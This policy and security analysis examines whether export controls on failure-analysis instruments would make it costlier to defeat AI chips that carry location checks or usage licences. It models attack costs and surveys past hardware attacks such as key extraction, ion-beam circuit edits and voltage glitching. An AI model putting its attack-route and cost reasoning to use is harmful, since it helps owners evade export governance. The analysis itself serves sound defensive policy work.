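# Whether export controls on failure-analysis equipment could raise the cost of defeating governed AI chips

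## What governed AI chips and failure-analysis tools are

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with a built-in mechanism that verifies, reports or limits how or where its owner uses it. Governments are interested in these chips because ordinary export rules apply mainly at the point of sale, and a processor can change hands many times afterwards. A chip that reports its location, or stops working when its permission runs out, would help a government enforce those rules after the sale.

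A governed chip is vulnerable because its owner can take it apart. Chip makers routinely examine finished chips to find out why they fail, which they call failure analysis. They use instruments that image, probe or alter very small circuits, and these work just as well on the circuits that govern a chip. Countries that make the instruments could refuse to export them to likely attackers. The question is how much harder that would make an attack.

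### Location checks and expiring licences

Location verification uses signal travel time to estimate where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over an encrypted connection. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives t seconds after the challenge was sent, the chip is at most c × t / 2 away, where c is the speed of light. A delay of ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers narrows down the region. Signals on real networks take indirect routes and are slowed by congestion, so a practical system has to estimate distance from typical delays, with some error. The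 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

An owner can delay the replies, but a regulator can treat a chip that replies late as if it were outside the approved countries. Copying the key is a much better attack. If the owner can read the key and load it into a second chip in an approved country, the second chip can answer the challenges while the first is used anywhere. The scheme therefore needs keys that owners cannot read.

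A usage licence lets a chip do a set amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down until the owner obtains a new licence from the issuer. The chip needs a meter that counts the work (in clock cycles, for instance) and a throttle that acts when the allowance runs out. The issuer signs each licence, numbers it so that nobody can use it twice, and ties it to one chip's identity number. In principle, this prevents forgery and copying, but the owner could still attack the meter, the throttle, or the memory that holds the chip's identity and the issuer's public key. Reading the public key doesn't help because it isn't secret, so the owner has to change something on the chip. Roughly speaking, location verification can be defeated by reading the chip and a usage licence by altering it, which require different instruments.

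### Why the owner is the hard adversary

Chip security has mostly protected users from other people, but the user of a governed chip may be the attacker, as O'Gara and colleagues note. This removes much of what a defender normally relies on. The owner can work for months in a private laboratory and controls the power supply, so a sensor that needs electricity may not work when the case is opened. Spare chips are for sale, so an attacker can ruin several while learning. The attacks that need serious instruments are mostly invasive, meaning that they open the chip's package and work on the silicon or its wiring.

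How much protection a chip needs depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the budget and skill to defeat. "Tamper-resistant" protection is too expensive for some attackers to defeat, but not for all. An export control on instruments belongs with tamper resistance because it would raise the attacker's costs, though without changing the chip. "Tamper-evident" protection doesn't stop an attack, but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing chips, by analogy with international nuclear inspections. Tamper evidence only works where inspectors can get access to the chips.

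### What exists in December 2026

Few governance mechanisms are built into chips today. The closest thing to a working one is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring tool from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the customer's servers that collects readings and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chip generations, the tool also uses cryptographic evidence that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact.

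On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre processors. O'Gara and colleagues give about the same number for training a single frontier AI system. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how it will check location during an audit. An owner who wanted to fool the present tool would probably begin with the server's software, and a microscope would not help with that.

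Congress is close to making some mechanism compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require protection against diversion for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill.

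The Chip Security Act's wording allows many ways to comply. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism, and periodic on-site audits qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals. Commerce could meet the Act with visits and paperwork, without requiring any change to chip designs. It would have up to a year after enactment to set the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips.

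The US chip rule of 19 November 2026, which is already in force, addresses a different problem, which is that Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, rates just under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

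The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list, on separate terms. In the Bureau's summary, the rule relies on licences, customer checks and reporting, with no mention of a mechanism on the chip. The rule may still create demand for one. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company will adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helps customers get approved.

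Expiring licences for governing AI chips are still a proposal, though Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on a chip through Intel On Demand. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but their designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms by readiness and classed secure on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years, followed by four more years before enough of the chips are in use. If work began now, enough would be in use some time between 2032 and 2034. An export control on instruments would have to be effective then, despite whatever attackers had acquired in the meantime.

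### The instruments

Four families of instrument matter most.

| Instrument | What it does | What a chip maker uses it for | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning electron microscope (SEM) | Images surfaces with an electron beam, at nanometre detail | Finding broken or misshapen wires and transistors | Knowledge of the design, including where its security circuits sit |
| Focused ion beam (FIB) | Cuts or deposits material with a fine beam of ions | Exposing a buried fault; making a circuit edit | A change that disables or bypasses part of the mechanism |
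| Optical probing | Reads electrical activity in a working chip with light, usually through its back | Finding where a signal goes wrong or arrives late | Secret values, such as a key, while the chip is using them |
| Electrical probing | Measures or drives signals through very fine needles | Testing a single suspect wire or transistor | The signal on a chosen wire, or control over it |

A circuit edit is a change to the wiring of a finished chip. Engineers normally make one to test a design correction before they pay for a new production run. The instrument works the same way whether the edit corrects the chip or sabotages it.

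O'Gara and colleagues say of failure analysis in general that semiconductor manufacturing requires methods for inspecting and modifying chips, and that these methods make it easier for attackers to do the same. They add that SEMs and FIBs are getting cheaper, but they give no prices and cite a 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues for the trend, so it is unclear how far prices have fallen. Falling prices would still tend to weaken an export control, because more people tend to get instruments as they become cheaper.

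The structures on a chip shrink with each new process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, though the name is not a measured dimension). The number of wiring layers is also growing, and designers now combine several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues think these changes can make a particular security feature harder to find and target. If so, the cheapest instruments may be of little use against a new AI chip, and export controls could focus on the most capable ones. That depends on how attacks on older chips scale to newer ones, which is an empirical question.

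### How export controls work

An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given recipient. A list-based control requires a licence because of the item's technical properties. The US control list already covers advanced AI chips (entry 3A090) and one class of SEM. An end-user control requires a licence because of who will receive the item or what it is for, even if the item is unremarkable. The US Commerce Department used an end-user control on 23 November, when it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a register of restricted recipients. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

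US controls also apply to goods after they leave the country. A re-export, meaning a shipment from one foreign country to another, can need a US licence just as the first sale did, and so can a transfer within one country. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also covers a later change of use, whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. A rule on instruments could in principle do the same, but instruments already in use are much harder to police than new shipments.

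Foreign-made goods can fall under US rules in two ways. First, they may contain US components, though they are normally exempt if the controlled US share of their value is small (the *de minimis* allowance). The November rule withdraws this allowance for covered chips when the seller has reason to know of a prohibited use, as Holland & Knight explain. Second, goods with no US parts can still need a licence under the foreign direct product rule if they were made with US technology or equipment.

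Both routes matter for failure analysis because Japanese and European companies make many of the instruments. The Match Act, bound for the same defence bill, would give US controls on chipmaking equipment a similar reach. US officials would negotiate with allies first and then impose controls beyond US borders, according to Eastland. The act would also require companies to get US permission to service restricted machines.

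No one appears to have published a proposal to restrict exports of failure-analysis instruments to protect governed AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues recognize that these instruments are a danger, but the protections they discuss are measures for the defender, such as enclosures that detect a break-in and memory that erases itself. The case for an export control has to draw on attacks on other kinds of chip, export rules with other purposes, the trade in new and used instruments, and chip designs that mostly don't exist yet.

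### Five kinds of cost

"Raising the cost" of an attack can mean five separate things, and a control might move one of them without touching the rest.

- Money is what the attacker spends on instruments, laboratory time, staff and ruined chips. A control could add a smuggler's markup. This would hurt a company far more than a state.

- Time runs from the first chip on the bench to a method that works, and then to enough working chips. It counts because AI chips age quickly. O'Gara and colleagues assume a lifetime of around three years, or a new generation every two, and a maker who fixes the weakness in the next generation sends the attacker back to the start. On those figures a one-year delay costs the attacker about a third of a chip's useful life.

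- Skill means people who can run the instruments and make sense of what they see. An equipment control affects it only indirectly, by leaving fewer machines to learn on. Engineers who already know the work keep their knowledge.

- The number of chips that an attacker can defeat may matter most. In a class break, one successful attack yields a result that defeats every chip of the same kind, such as a flaw that software can then exploit everywhere. In a per-chip attack, somebody has to repeat the physical work on each chip. Attack capacity then depends on tool-hours, one tool-hour being an hour of work on one instrument. Some mechanisms fail well before every chip does. Where the rule limits how many chips may work together, O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could act as a bridge between supposedly separate clusters.

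- The chance of detection depends on marks left on the chip, on inspections, and on the trail behind the instruments themselves. A licence application puts a buyer's name and stated purpose in front of an official, and a smuggling network can leak. This weighs on an attacker who wants to stay hidden. O'Gara and colleagues also allow for openly hostile attackers, who will spend heavily and do not care who finds out, and against them it counts for almost nothing.

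## How a tool control would enter the cost of an attack

An attacker who sets out to defeat many governed chips pays for some things once and for others on every chip. For N chips, the total cost is

C(N) = F + N × p

F is the fixed cost, which covers research, staff, the sample chips that the team ruins while learning, and the instruments it needs for that work. The cost per chip, p, is

p = h × (t + w) + q × V

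where h is the number of tool-hours each chip takes, t is the hourly cost of the tool, w is the hourly cost of the person running it, q is the share of chips that the work destroys, and V is what a chip is worth.

An export control on failure-analysis instruments could change most of these terms. More expensive instruments raise t and F, while worse instruments raise h and q. The formula doesn't include a late start, or a shortage of instruments, which limits how many chips the attacker can treat in a year regardless of the cost per chip.

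### The cheapest route

The formula gives the cost of one method of defeating the chip. An attacker with several methods will use the cheapest, so a control can raise the attacker's cost only to that of the cheapest method it doesn't affect. Suppose a control raises the cost of an ion-beam attack from $5,000 to $14,000 a chip, but another attack with uncontrolled tools costs $6,000. The attacker will switch to the second attack, so the control adds only $1,000 a chip. If the uncontrolled method was already the cheapest, the control adds nothing.

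Attackers often bypass the protection that is hard to break. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020), a textbook chapter on devices that must resist whoever is holding them, describes one example. From 2000 to 2005, Anderson's group worked on the IBM 4758, a security processor for banks with the highest US government rating for tamper resistance. The group never found a way through the hardware, but it extracted keys by sending the processor a series of permitted commands from the host computer.

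The iPhone 5c is a similar case. Its encryption key is stored in tiny fuses that are visible under an electron microscope, but reading them would destroy the chip. Anderson's colleague Sergei Skorobogatov instead worked on the phone's separate memory chip, which was enough to bypass the limit on PIN guesses. To open one of these phones, the FBI paid a forensics company that turned out to be using a software flaw.

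Some physical attacks are cheap too. In *Part II* of a three-part proposal for governed AI hardware, Petrie and Aarne (2025) say that the most common physical attack on secure boot, the check that a chip runs only firmware signed by its maker, is a brief disturbance of the supply voltage. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, puts the equipment for such electrical disturbances in its cheapest class, at up to €10,000, in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). If such an attack worked on a governed AI chip, the attacker would not need an ion beam, and controlling ion beams would not make the attack more expensive. Petrie and Aarne specifically require protection against non-invasive attacks because those attacks scale. An instrument control would therefore be useful only for chips whose designers had already blocked the cheap attacks.

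### Class breaks and per-chip attacks

Whether F or p dominates depends on what a successful attack yields. Pay-TV cards often shared one secret key, so pirates who broke one card could make as many counterfeits as they liked. Someone who breaks a bank card can only steal from that account, as Anderson points out. The location check described earlier is closer to the bank card case because each chip has its own key, so an attacker who wants 1,000 keys has to extract each one separately.

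Separate keys don't rule out a class break, because an attacker studying a few chips may find a firmware flaw that affects every chip. An attack can also be mixed, needing the best instruments for the research but much cheaper ones for each chip afterwards. Anderson reports that reverse-engineering firms in China charge about 30 cents per gate (a gate is a small logic circuit), so reconstructing a typical smartcard of 100,000 gates costs $30,000. After that, each cloned card costs only as much as reading out its memory. The attacker can also search the reconstructed design for weaknesses to exploit without an ion beam. In a mixed attack, a control on the best instruments raises F but not p.

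Reconstructing a whole AI chip at that price would be far too expensive. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is 20 billion gates, which would cost $6 billion, although much of the chip is repeated circuitry that an attacker would pay to copy only once. An attacker would look only for the security circuits, which can be tiny. One proposal that Ansari describes uses blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors, which would cost about $3,000 each at the smartcard rate. The rate for the much finer circuits of an AI chip is presumably higher, and the attacker has to find the block first. Anderson notes that security logic can be hidden among the billions of other transistors on a large chip. Finding it would take skilled people, whom he considers scarcer than equipment.

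### A per-chip attack in numbers

The two inputs that matter most, $3 million for a high-end FIB and $30,000 for an AI chip, are assumptions. ENISA supports only a minimum price for the FIB, since it puts high-end models in a class that starts at €200,000.

If the attacker runs the $3 million instrument for 6,000 hours a year over five years, it costs $100 an hour before maintenance. Suppose each chip costs $30,000 and takes 10 hours, labour costs $100 an hour, and the work destroys 10% of the chips. An attempt then costs $5,000 on average, of which $2,000 is instrument time and labour and $3,000 is ruined chips.

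University laboratories rent out FIBs, often combined with an SEM, and their rates provide a check on the hourly figures. Commercial customers pay $102 an hour at Virginia Tech (*Instrument Rates*, 2025), $138 at the University of Utah (*Industry User Rates*), $175 at Clemson University (*Billing Rates*) and $263 at NC State. Three of the four also quote a rate for outside academic users, ranging from $72 to $96. Anderson put the usual price at about $100 in 2020. Staff time costs commercial customers another $92 an hour at Virginia Tech and $144 at Utah, and the University of Illinois charges $280 for instrument and operator together. At the combined rates of Virginia Tech, Illinois and Utah, an attempt costs between $4,900 and $5,800, so the assumed $200 an hour looks about right.

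These are general research instruments, however, and one that can edit the latest AI chips may well cost more to run. University staff might also question a customer who brought in large numbers of AI chips.

A control could raise the price of the instrument or force the attacker to use a worse one. Doubling the price would bring the cost of an attempt to $6,000. Using worse instruments that destroy 40% of the chips would bring it to $14,000, even if they are no slower. The gap is wider per working chip, because the cost of failed attempts is spread over the chips that survive.

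| Case | Cost per attempt | Cost per working chip | Tool-years for 100,000 working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $5,000 | $5,600 | 185 |
| Tool price doubles | $6,000 | $6,700 | 185 |
| Worse tools destroy 40% of chips | $14,000 | $23,300 | 278 |

The instrument's price has little effect on the cost of an attack because heavy use spreads it over thousands of chips. Each extra million dollars adds $333 to an attempt. To double the cost of an attack through price alone, a control would have to raise the instrument's price from $3 million to $18 million.

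The instrument's price matters more if each chip takes much longer. At 100 hours a chip, doubling the price raises the cost of an attempt from $23,000 to $33,000. Price also matters more if the attacker needs to finish in a year and can neither resell the instruments nor use them again. That attacker pays $500 an hour for them, and doubling the price raises the cost of an attempt from $9,000 to $14,000.

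The quality of the instrument has a large effect on cost because AI chips are expensive. Losing an extra 30% of chips costs an average of $9,000 per chip for $30,000 processors, but only 60 cents for $2 smartcards. Experience with smartcards is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker would pay for a good instrument. The 40% is a guess, and the real figure depends on how much worse the uncontrolled instruments are on the particular chip. An enclosure that permanently disables the processor when it detects a break-in, as Petrie and Aarne propose, would make clumsy work more expensive.

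Tool capacity is a separate constraint. Treating 100,000 chips, about the number that O'Gara and colleagues give for training one frontier system, takes a million tool-hours. That is 167 tool-years, or 185 if the attacker needs 100,000 chips that still work afterwards. One instrument costs $600,000 a year and treats 600 chips in that time, worth $18 million on these assumptions, so an attacker who can find another instrument will readily pay double for it.

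If an attacker can't buy more instruments at any price, the number it has limits how many chips it can treat. With 20 instruments, it could treat 36,000 chips in three years, by which time the chips would be close to obsolete. Halving the number of instruments would halve the number of chips, however rich the attacker was. Instruments the attacker already has count towards the 20, so a control on new sales would take effect slowly.

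### A class break in numbers

Suppose a $10 million project achieves a class break, and $3 million of the budget goes to equipment. Spread over 100,000 chips, the project costs $100 a chip. Doubling the price of the equipment raises that to $130.

The $10 million is also an assumption, but past attacks suggest it is not absurd. Anderson wrote in 2007 that an attempt to break a good smartcard could take a year and more than a million dollars and still fail. Companies that wanted to sell unauthorised accessories for the PlayStation 2 needed several years and millions of dollars to get past its authentication chips.

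The project might rent time on an instrument instead of buying one. At NC State's commercial rate, $3 million pays for more than 11,000 hours on a FIB, or nearly two years of heavy use. In 1991 IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and assumed that only the funded organisations would have the most advanced tools. Anderson calls that scheme dated, because clever outsiders now rent the same equipment.

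A control on instruments may also change which kind of attack is worth trying. Leaving aside the cost of the research that a per-chip attack needs, a $10 million class break is cheaper than paying $5,000 per chip once the attacker wants more than 2,000 chips. If a control raises the per-chip cost to $14,000, that threshold falls to about 700 chips. There may be no flaw that allows a class break, but the more a control raises the cost of per-chip attacks, the more an attacker would spend looking for one.

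Delay can be far more expensive than equipment. Suppose a $30,000 chip loses its value evenly over the three-year lifetime that O'Gara and colleagues assume. Petrie and Aarne cite a similar estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Over three years, the chip would lose $10,000 a year, or about $27 a day. Doubling the equipment bill for the class break would add $30 a chip, about the same as one day's delay. A year's delay on 100,000 chips would cost $1 billion if the chips sat idle, but the attacker could lose less by running them within the rules in the meantime or buying them later.

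It is harder to say whether a control would cause such a delay. A class break may need only one good instrument for a few months, so to delay it a control would have to keep the attacker from every suitable instrument, including rented ones. A per-chip attack on 100,000 chips needs dozens of instruments even over three years, and an attacker would probably struggle to get that many quickly if sellers refused.

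A control that only makes instruments more expensive is hardly worth having, at least against attackers who can afford thousands of AI chips. It could matter if it left attackers with instruments that ruin many more chips, kept the number of instruments small, or delayed the work by months. In each case, the control has to stop sales so that attackers can't solve the problem by spending more.

### The European rating for smartcard attacks

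Smartcard certifiers weigh equipment against time, skill and samples using a method called attack potential. It comes from JHAS, an expert group that Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes as industry-led, with members from certification bodies, test laboratories, developers and users. ENISA based version 2 of its guidance on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) applies version 2 to certifications started since 29 December 2025. The points below are from ENISA's February 2025 text.

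An evaluator scores an attack in two parts, identification and exploitation, and adds the scores. Identification covers inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation covers repeating it on another device with the inventor's instructions. This is close to the split between F and p, except that exploitation covers one further device, not N.

Five factors count in both phases: time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design and the number of samples. A sixth factor, for special test samples that are easier to attack, counts only in the identification phase. The device gets no rating if the total is below 16 points. A total of 16 to 20 means the device resists attackers with "basic" potential. The higher bands are "enhanced-basic" (21 to 24), "moderate" (25 to 30) and "high" (31 or more).

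For equipment, ENISA uses the purchase price, new or refurbished, as the main guide.

| Equipment class | Purchase price | Examples | Identification points | Exploitation points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to €10,000 | Voltage supply, simple optical microscope | 1 | 2 |
| Specialized | €10,000 to €200,000 | Low-end FIB, low-end SEM, probing workstation | 3 | 4 |
| Bespoke | Over €200,000 | High-end FIB, high-end SEM | 5 | 6 |
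| Multiple bespoke | Several bespoke types for separate steps | A combination of the above | 7 | 8 |

In an illustrative attack that needs a high-end FIB, an expert team working only from public information takes more than a month and uses 10 to 29 sample chips to develop it. An expert can then repeat the attack in less than a day with fewer than 10 chips.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
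|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment (bespoke) | 5 | 6 |
| Special test samples | 0 | Not applicable |
| Total | 16 | 13 |

The total is 29 points, which is moderate. ENISA allows evaluators to reconsider the bespoke class where attackers can rent the equipment. If an evaluator therefore moves the FIB down to specialized, the attack loses two points in each phase and scores 25, which is still moderate. If the attackers also needed documents that the chip maker releases only under a confidentiality agreement, both totals would be two points higher, giving 31 (high) without easy access to the FIB and 27 (moderate) with it. Whether the four-point difference changes the rating therefore depends on the rest of the attack's score.

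The expertise score is the same in both versions. ENISA gives the FIB as an example of a tool that takes an expert to run even when the attack is simple and well known, so renting one doesn't remove the need for expertise.

If the attack reveals a master key that all the chips share, ENISA gives no points for exploitation, because the instructions already contain the key. The sum falls to 16 with a bespoke FIB and 14 with a specialized one, so easy access to a FIB lowers the sum by two points instead of four. Under the guidance, an attack with bespoke equipment should also be rated at least moderate, which an evaluator would have to reconcile with a sum of 16.

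The points are conventions that experts agreed on, and nobody can convert them into dollars. In identification, a bespoke instrument, an expert and more than a month's work each score five points, though they may not cost the same. ENISA says that the prices in its equipment classes are not the cost of an attack. The scale also suits smartcards better than AI chips. Using fewer than 10 samples adds no points, yet nine AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $270,000, more than some bespoke instruments.

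The rating also measures the effect of an export control only coarsely. ENISA's definition of bespoke equipment includes tools whose distribution is controlled or restricted, so a control on low-end FIBs might move them up to that class and add four points, if evaluators gave the restriction more weight than the price. A high-end FIB is already bespoke, so the attack would still score 29 even if a control doubled the tool's price or halved the number that attackers have.

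## Whether attacks made with older tools carry over to AI chips

According to *Tamper Resistance*, smartcard makers relied until about 1995 partly on the small size of the chips, the secrecy of their designs and attackers' inability to get chip-testing tools. Satellite broadcasters encrypted popular programmes in 1993, which gave students and pirates a reason to break the cards, and the tools turned out to be fairly easy to get.

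Attackers have broken secure chips with old, second-hand or rented failure-analysis tools. If those tools also work on governed AI chips, export controls on new ones would achieve little.

The evidence for the objection comes almost entirely from chips much simpler than an AI processor. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most if not all physical attacks on language-model systems so far have targeted software running on ordinary chips, but it predicts attacks on more specialised hardware as well. Any estimate of how far the older attacks carry over is therefore an extrapolation, and the answer depends on which part of the chip the attacker needs to reach.

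### What attackers have broken, and with what

| Published | Target | Process node | Tools | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pay-TV smartcards | Features of 500 to 1,000 nm | Optical microscope and probing station, new or second-hand | Hours to weeks | Stored programs and keys |
| 2010 | Infineon SLE 66 security chip | Not reported | FIB and electron microscope, age not reported | 6 to 9 months, then 6 to 7 hours a chip | Stored code and keys |
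| 2018 | Xilinx UltraScale programmable chip | 20 nm | Laser-based failure-analysis equipment, age not reported | Under 7 hours to develop | A stored encryption key |
| 2025 | Raspberry Pi RP2350 microcontroller | 40 nm | Combined FIB and SEM, a model from about 2001 | 3 days of study, then a day and a few hours a chip | Stored bits, merged in pairs |

The smartcards were the easiest target. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) reports that pirates had reverse-engineered almost every type of processor used in European pay-TV cards since about 1994. A new probing workstation cost tens of thousands of dollars, but a patient attacker could assemble the tools second-hand for under $10,000. Focused ion beam (FIB) machines cost less than half a million dollars, more than 100 organisations had one, and companies rented them out for a few hundred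 dollars an hour. Attackers didn't need a FIB for most cards, because the cards had only two layers of wiring and their circuits were visible under an optical microscope. Kömmerling and Kuhn expected that attackers might need more expensive tools for later cards, which would have more layers and finer features.

Christopher Tarnovsky, a security engineer, attacked a harder chip, from Infineon's SLE 66 family, in 2010. Many PCs used SLE 66 chips as their Trusted Platform Module, a separate chip that holds the computer's keys. The chips had a fine wire mesh that disabled them if it was broken. Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) puts the project at six months and about $200,000 at commercial rates. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) gives nine months, with microscope time at $350 an hour. Tarnovsky told Wilson that it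 took so long mainly because he was learning how to do it.

Optical attacks came later. *No Place to Hide* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2016) used a laser to read secret data from a 60 nm programmable chip, which customers configure after buying it. This was a proof of concept on the researchers' own circuit. *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues, 2017) applied the technique to the encryption that protects a customer's configuration. *Key Extraction using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2018) reports reading a stored key from a Xilinx UltraScale chip with an attack that took less than seven hours to develop. These researchers used equipment made for chip debugging, but a low-cost setup has since extracted a full 256-bit key in the same way.

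The RP2350 chip best supports the objection. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reads the chip's permanent memory, which stores each bit as a very thin layer of insulation that is either intact or broken down. A vendor had called such memory "virtually impossible" to read by physical attack. The team worked out the memory's layout in about three days with two test chips. Reading another chip then took a day of preparation and a few hours on the instrument.

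The method can't tell which of two neighbouring bits is set, so the result was incomplete. Zonenberg and colleagues think many products store a single key with the neighbouring bits blank, in which case the attacker gets the whole key. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), published by IOActive, the security firm where the team works, adds that a real attacker would probably buy several samples because some might be damaged.

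The team used an FEI Strata 235. Moov, a used-equipment marketplace, has listed one built in 2001. The University of California, Santa Barbara has one that runs on Windows NT, according to its *FEI DB235 Dual-Beam Focus Ion Beam System (FIB) w/ EDS*.

Only this case of the four clearly involved an old instrument. The smartcard pirates had second-hand tools, and Tarnovsky's cost figures are hourly rates, but the tools in those cases weren't necessarily outdated for the chips they were used on.

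Even the Strata was less outdated than it looks. The RP2350 is a recent product, but it uses a 40 nm process that TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, began producing chips with in about 2008. The Strata was therefore only about seven years older than the process, though more than 20 years older than the chip. TSMC's 5 nm process, from which the H100's is derived, started in 2020, so a tool with the same lag would date from about 2013. One case is weak evidence for a rule, but it suggests that a tool's age should be judged relative to the chip's process.

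A better technique can also remove the need for a more powerful tool. Before this attack, the known way to see the broken insulation was to cut out samples and examine them with a transmission electron microscope, which is more powerful than an SEM. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that reading a 256-bit key that way would cost more than half a million dollars. Their method senses electrical charge, so it doesn't have to resolve the break. At the University of Washington's rate of $365 an hour for a FIB with staff help, five hours would cost about $1,800, plus the day of preparation. A control on transmission electron microscopes would have looked sensible before someone found this method.

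### Beam width and wire width

Chip wires have shrunk much faster than the advertised width of ion beams, which has barely changed in decades. Kömmerling and Kuhn gave 5 to 10 nanometres in 1999, the Strata's beam is 7 nanometres wide, and *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) gives a precision of 5 nanometres for a more modern ZEISS instrument.

| Chip | Width of the finest wires | Compared with a 7 nm beam |
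|---|---|---|
| 1999 smartcard | 500 nm | 71 times as wide |
| RP2350 (40 nm node) | About 60 nm | 9 times as wide |
| AI processor (5 nm generation) | About 15 nm | Twice as wide |

The smartcard figure is the smallest feature size in Kömmerling and Kuhn's range. The other two are round numbers typical of those generations, not measurements of particular chips. They are based on the assumption that the finest wires repeat every 120 and 30 nanometres, with gaps as wide as the wires.

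The Strata's electron beam can resolve details as small as 3 nanometres, which is less than the width of an AI processor's finest wires. An SEM of that age could therefore probably image the layout of an AI chip, though it would take a long time to cover a large area.

Cutting is harder than imaging because the advertised beam width applies to a weak beam, and removing material usually takes a stronger and wider one. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports minimum widths of 14 nanometres for deep, narrow cuts made with an alternative to the usual gallium ions. This is a physical width, unrelated to the "14 nm" node. If the gap between two wires is 15 nanometres, a perfectly centred 14-nanometre hole clears each wire by half a nanometre.

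The operator also has to find the right place. Kömmerling and Kuhn put the positioning error at 150 nanometres when no surface features are visible. An error that size was acceptable on a smartcard, but on the AI chip it spans five wires and the gaps between them.

The problem gets worse with depth, because the FIBs of 1999 could make holes only up to 12 times as deep as they were wide. A hole 3 micrometres deep, which may not get through all the wiring of a large processor, would be at least 250 nanometres wide, enough to cut about eight of the finest wires. *Defense-in-Depth* treats this ratio of depth to width as a key measure of a FIB's capability, because a narrower hole is less likely to damage the wires around it.

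An attacker can avoid most of the wiring by going in through the back of the chip. Kömmerling and Kuhn doubted that pirates had tried this by 1999, but the *Roadmap* lists it among the industry's normal uses of FIBs. Wires in the upper layers are also much wider than those at the bottom, so a security signal routed there would be easier to cut. Chip designers can keep such signals out of the upper layers if they plan for it.

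Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that chips below 7 nm have features smaller than the resolution of most common FIB editing tools. If resolution means the finest detail a FIB can image, this seems too strong, at least for wires. The claim is more plausible if resolution means the smallest change an old gallium tool can make without damaging something else, which is what matters for an edit.

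### Security chips outside the processor

A governance mechanism could sit in a separate security chip on the circuit board. Makers usually build such chips on older, cheaper processes, so an old FIB would have much larger wires to work on than in the AI chip itself. Tarnovsky's attack is a close precedent.

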